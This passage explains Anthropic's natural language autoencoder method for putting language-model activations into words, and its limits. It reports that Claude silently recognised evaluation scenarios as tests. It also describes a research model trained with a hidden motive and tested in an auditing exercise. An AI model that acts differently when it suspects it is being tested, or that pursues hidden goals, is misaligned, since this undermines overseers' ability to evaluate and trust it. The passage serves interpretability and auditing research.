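Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such method, which uses three copies of a model. The first is the model under study. The second takes an activation from the first and describes it in words. The third reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, since a description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the same information.

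As Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, the descriptions showed that it had chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before it reached the end of the line. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16 per cent of the descriptions contained signs that the model recognized the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26 per cent on a widely used set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in real conversations.

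Anthropic also tested the descriptions on a case with a known answer. Researchers had trained a small model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator had to find the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3 per cent with other tools, so the descriptions clearly helped, but the investigator still usually failed.

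Unlike Soar's trace, which records which rules fired, the descriptions are not a record of the model's reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the descriptions became more informative during training, although the training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful or even for making sense to people. Some descriptions include invented details, such as one that mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the text, but a false statement about what the model was thinking can't be checked this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

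The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, so an investigator has to choose which parts of the transcript to examine, and needs some idea beforehand of where the important reasoning took place.
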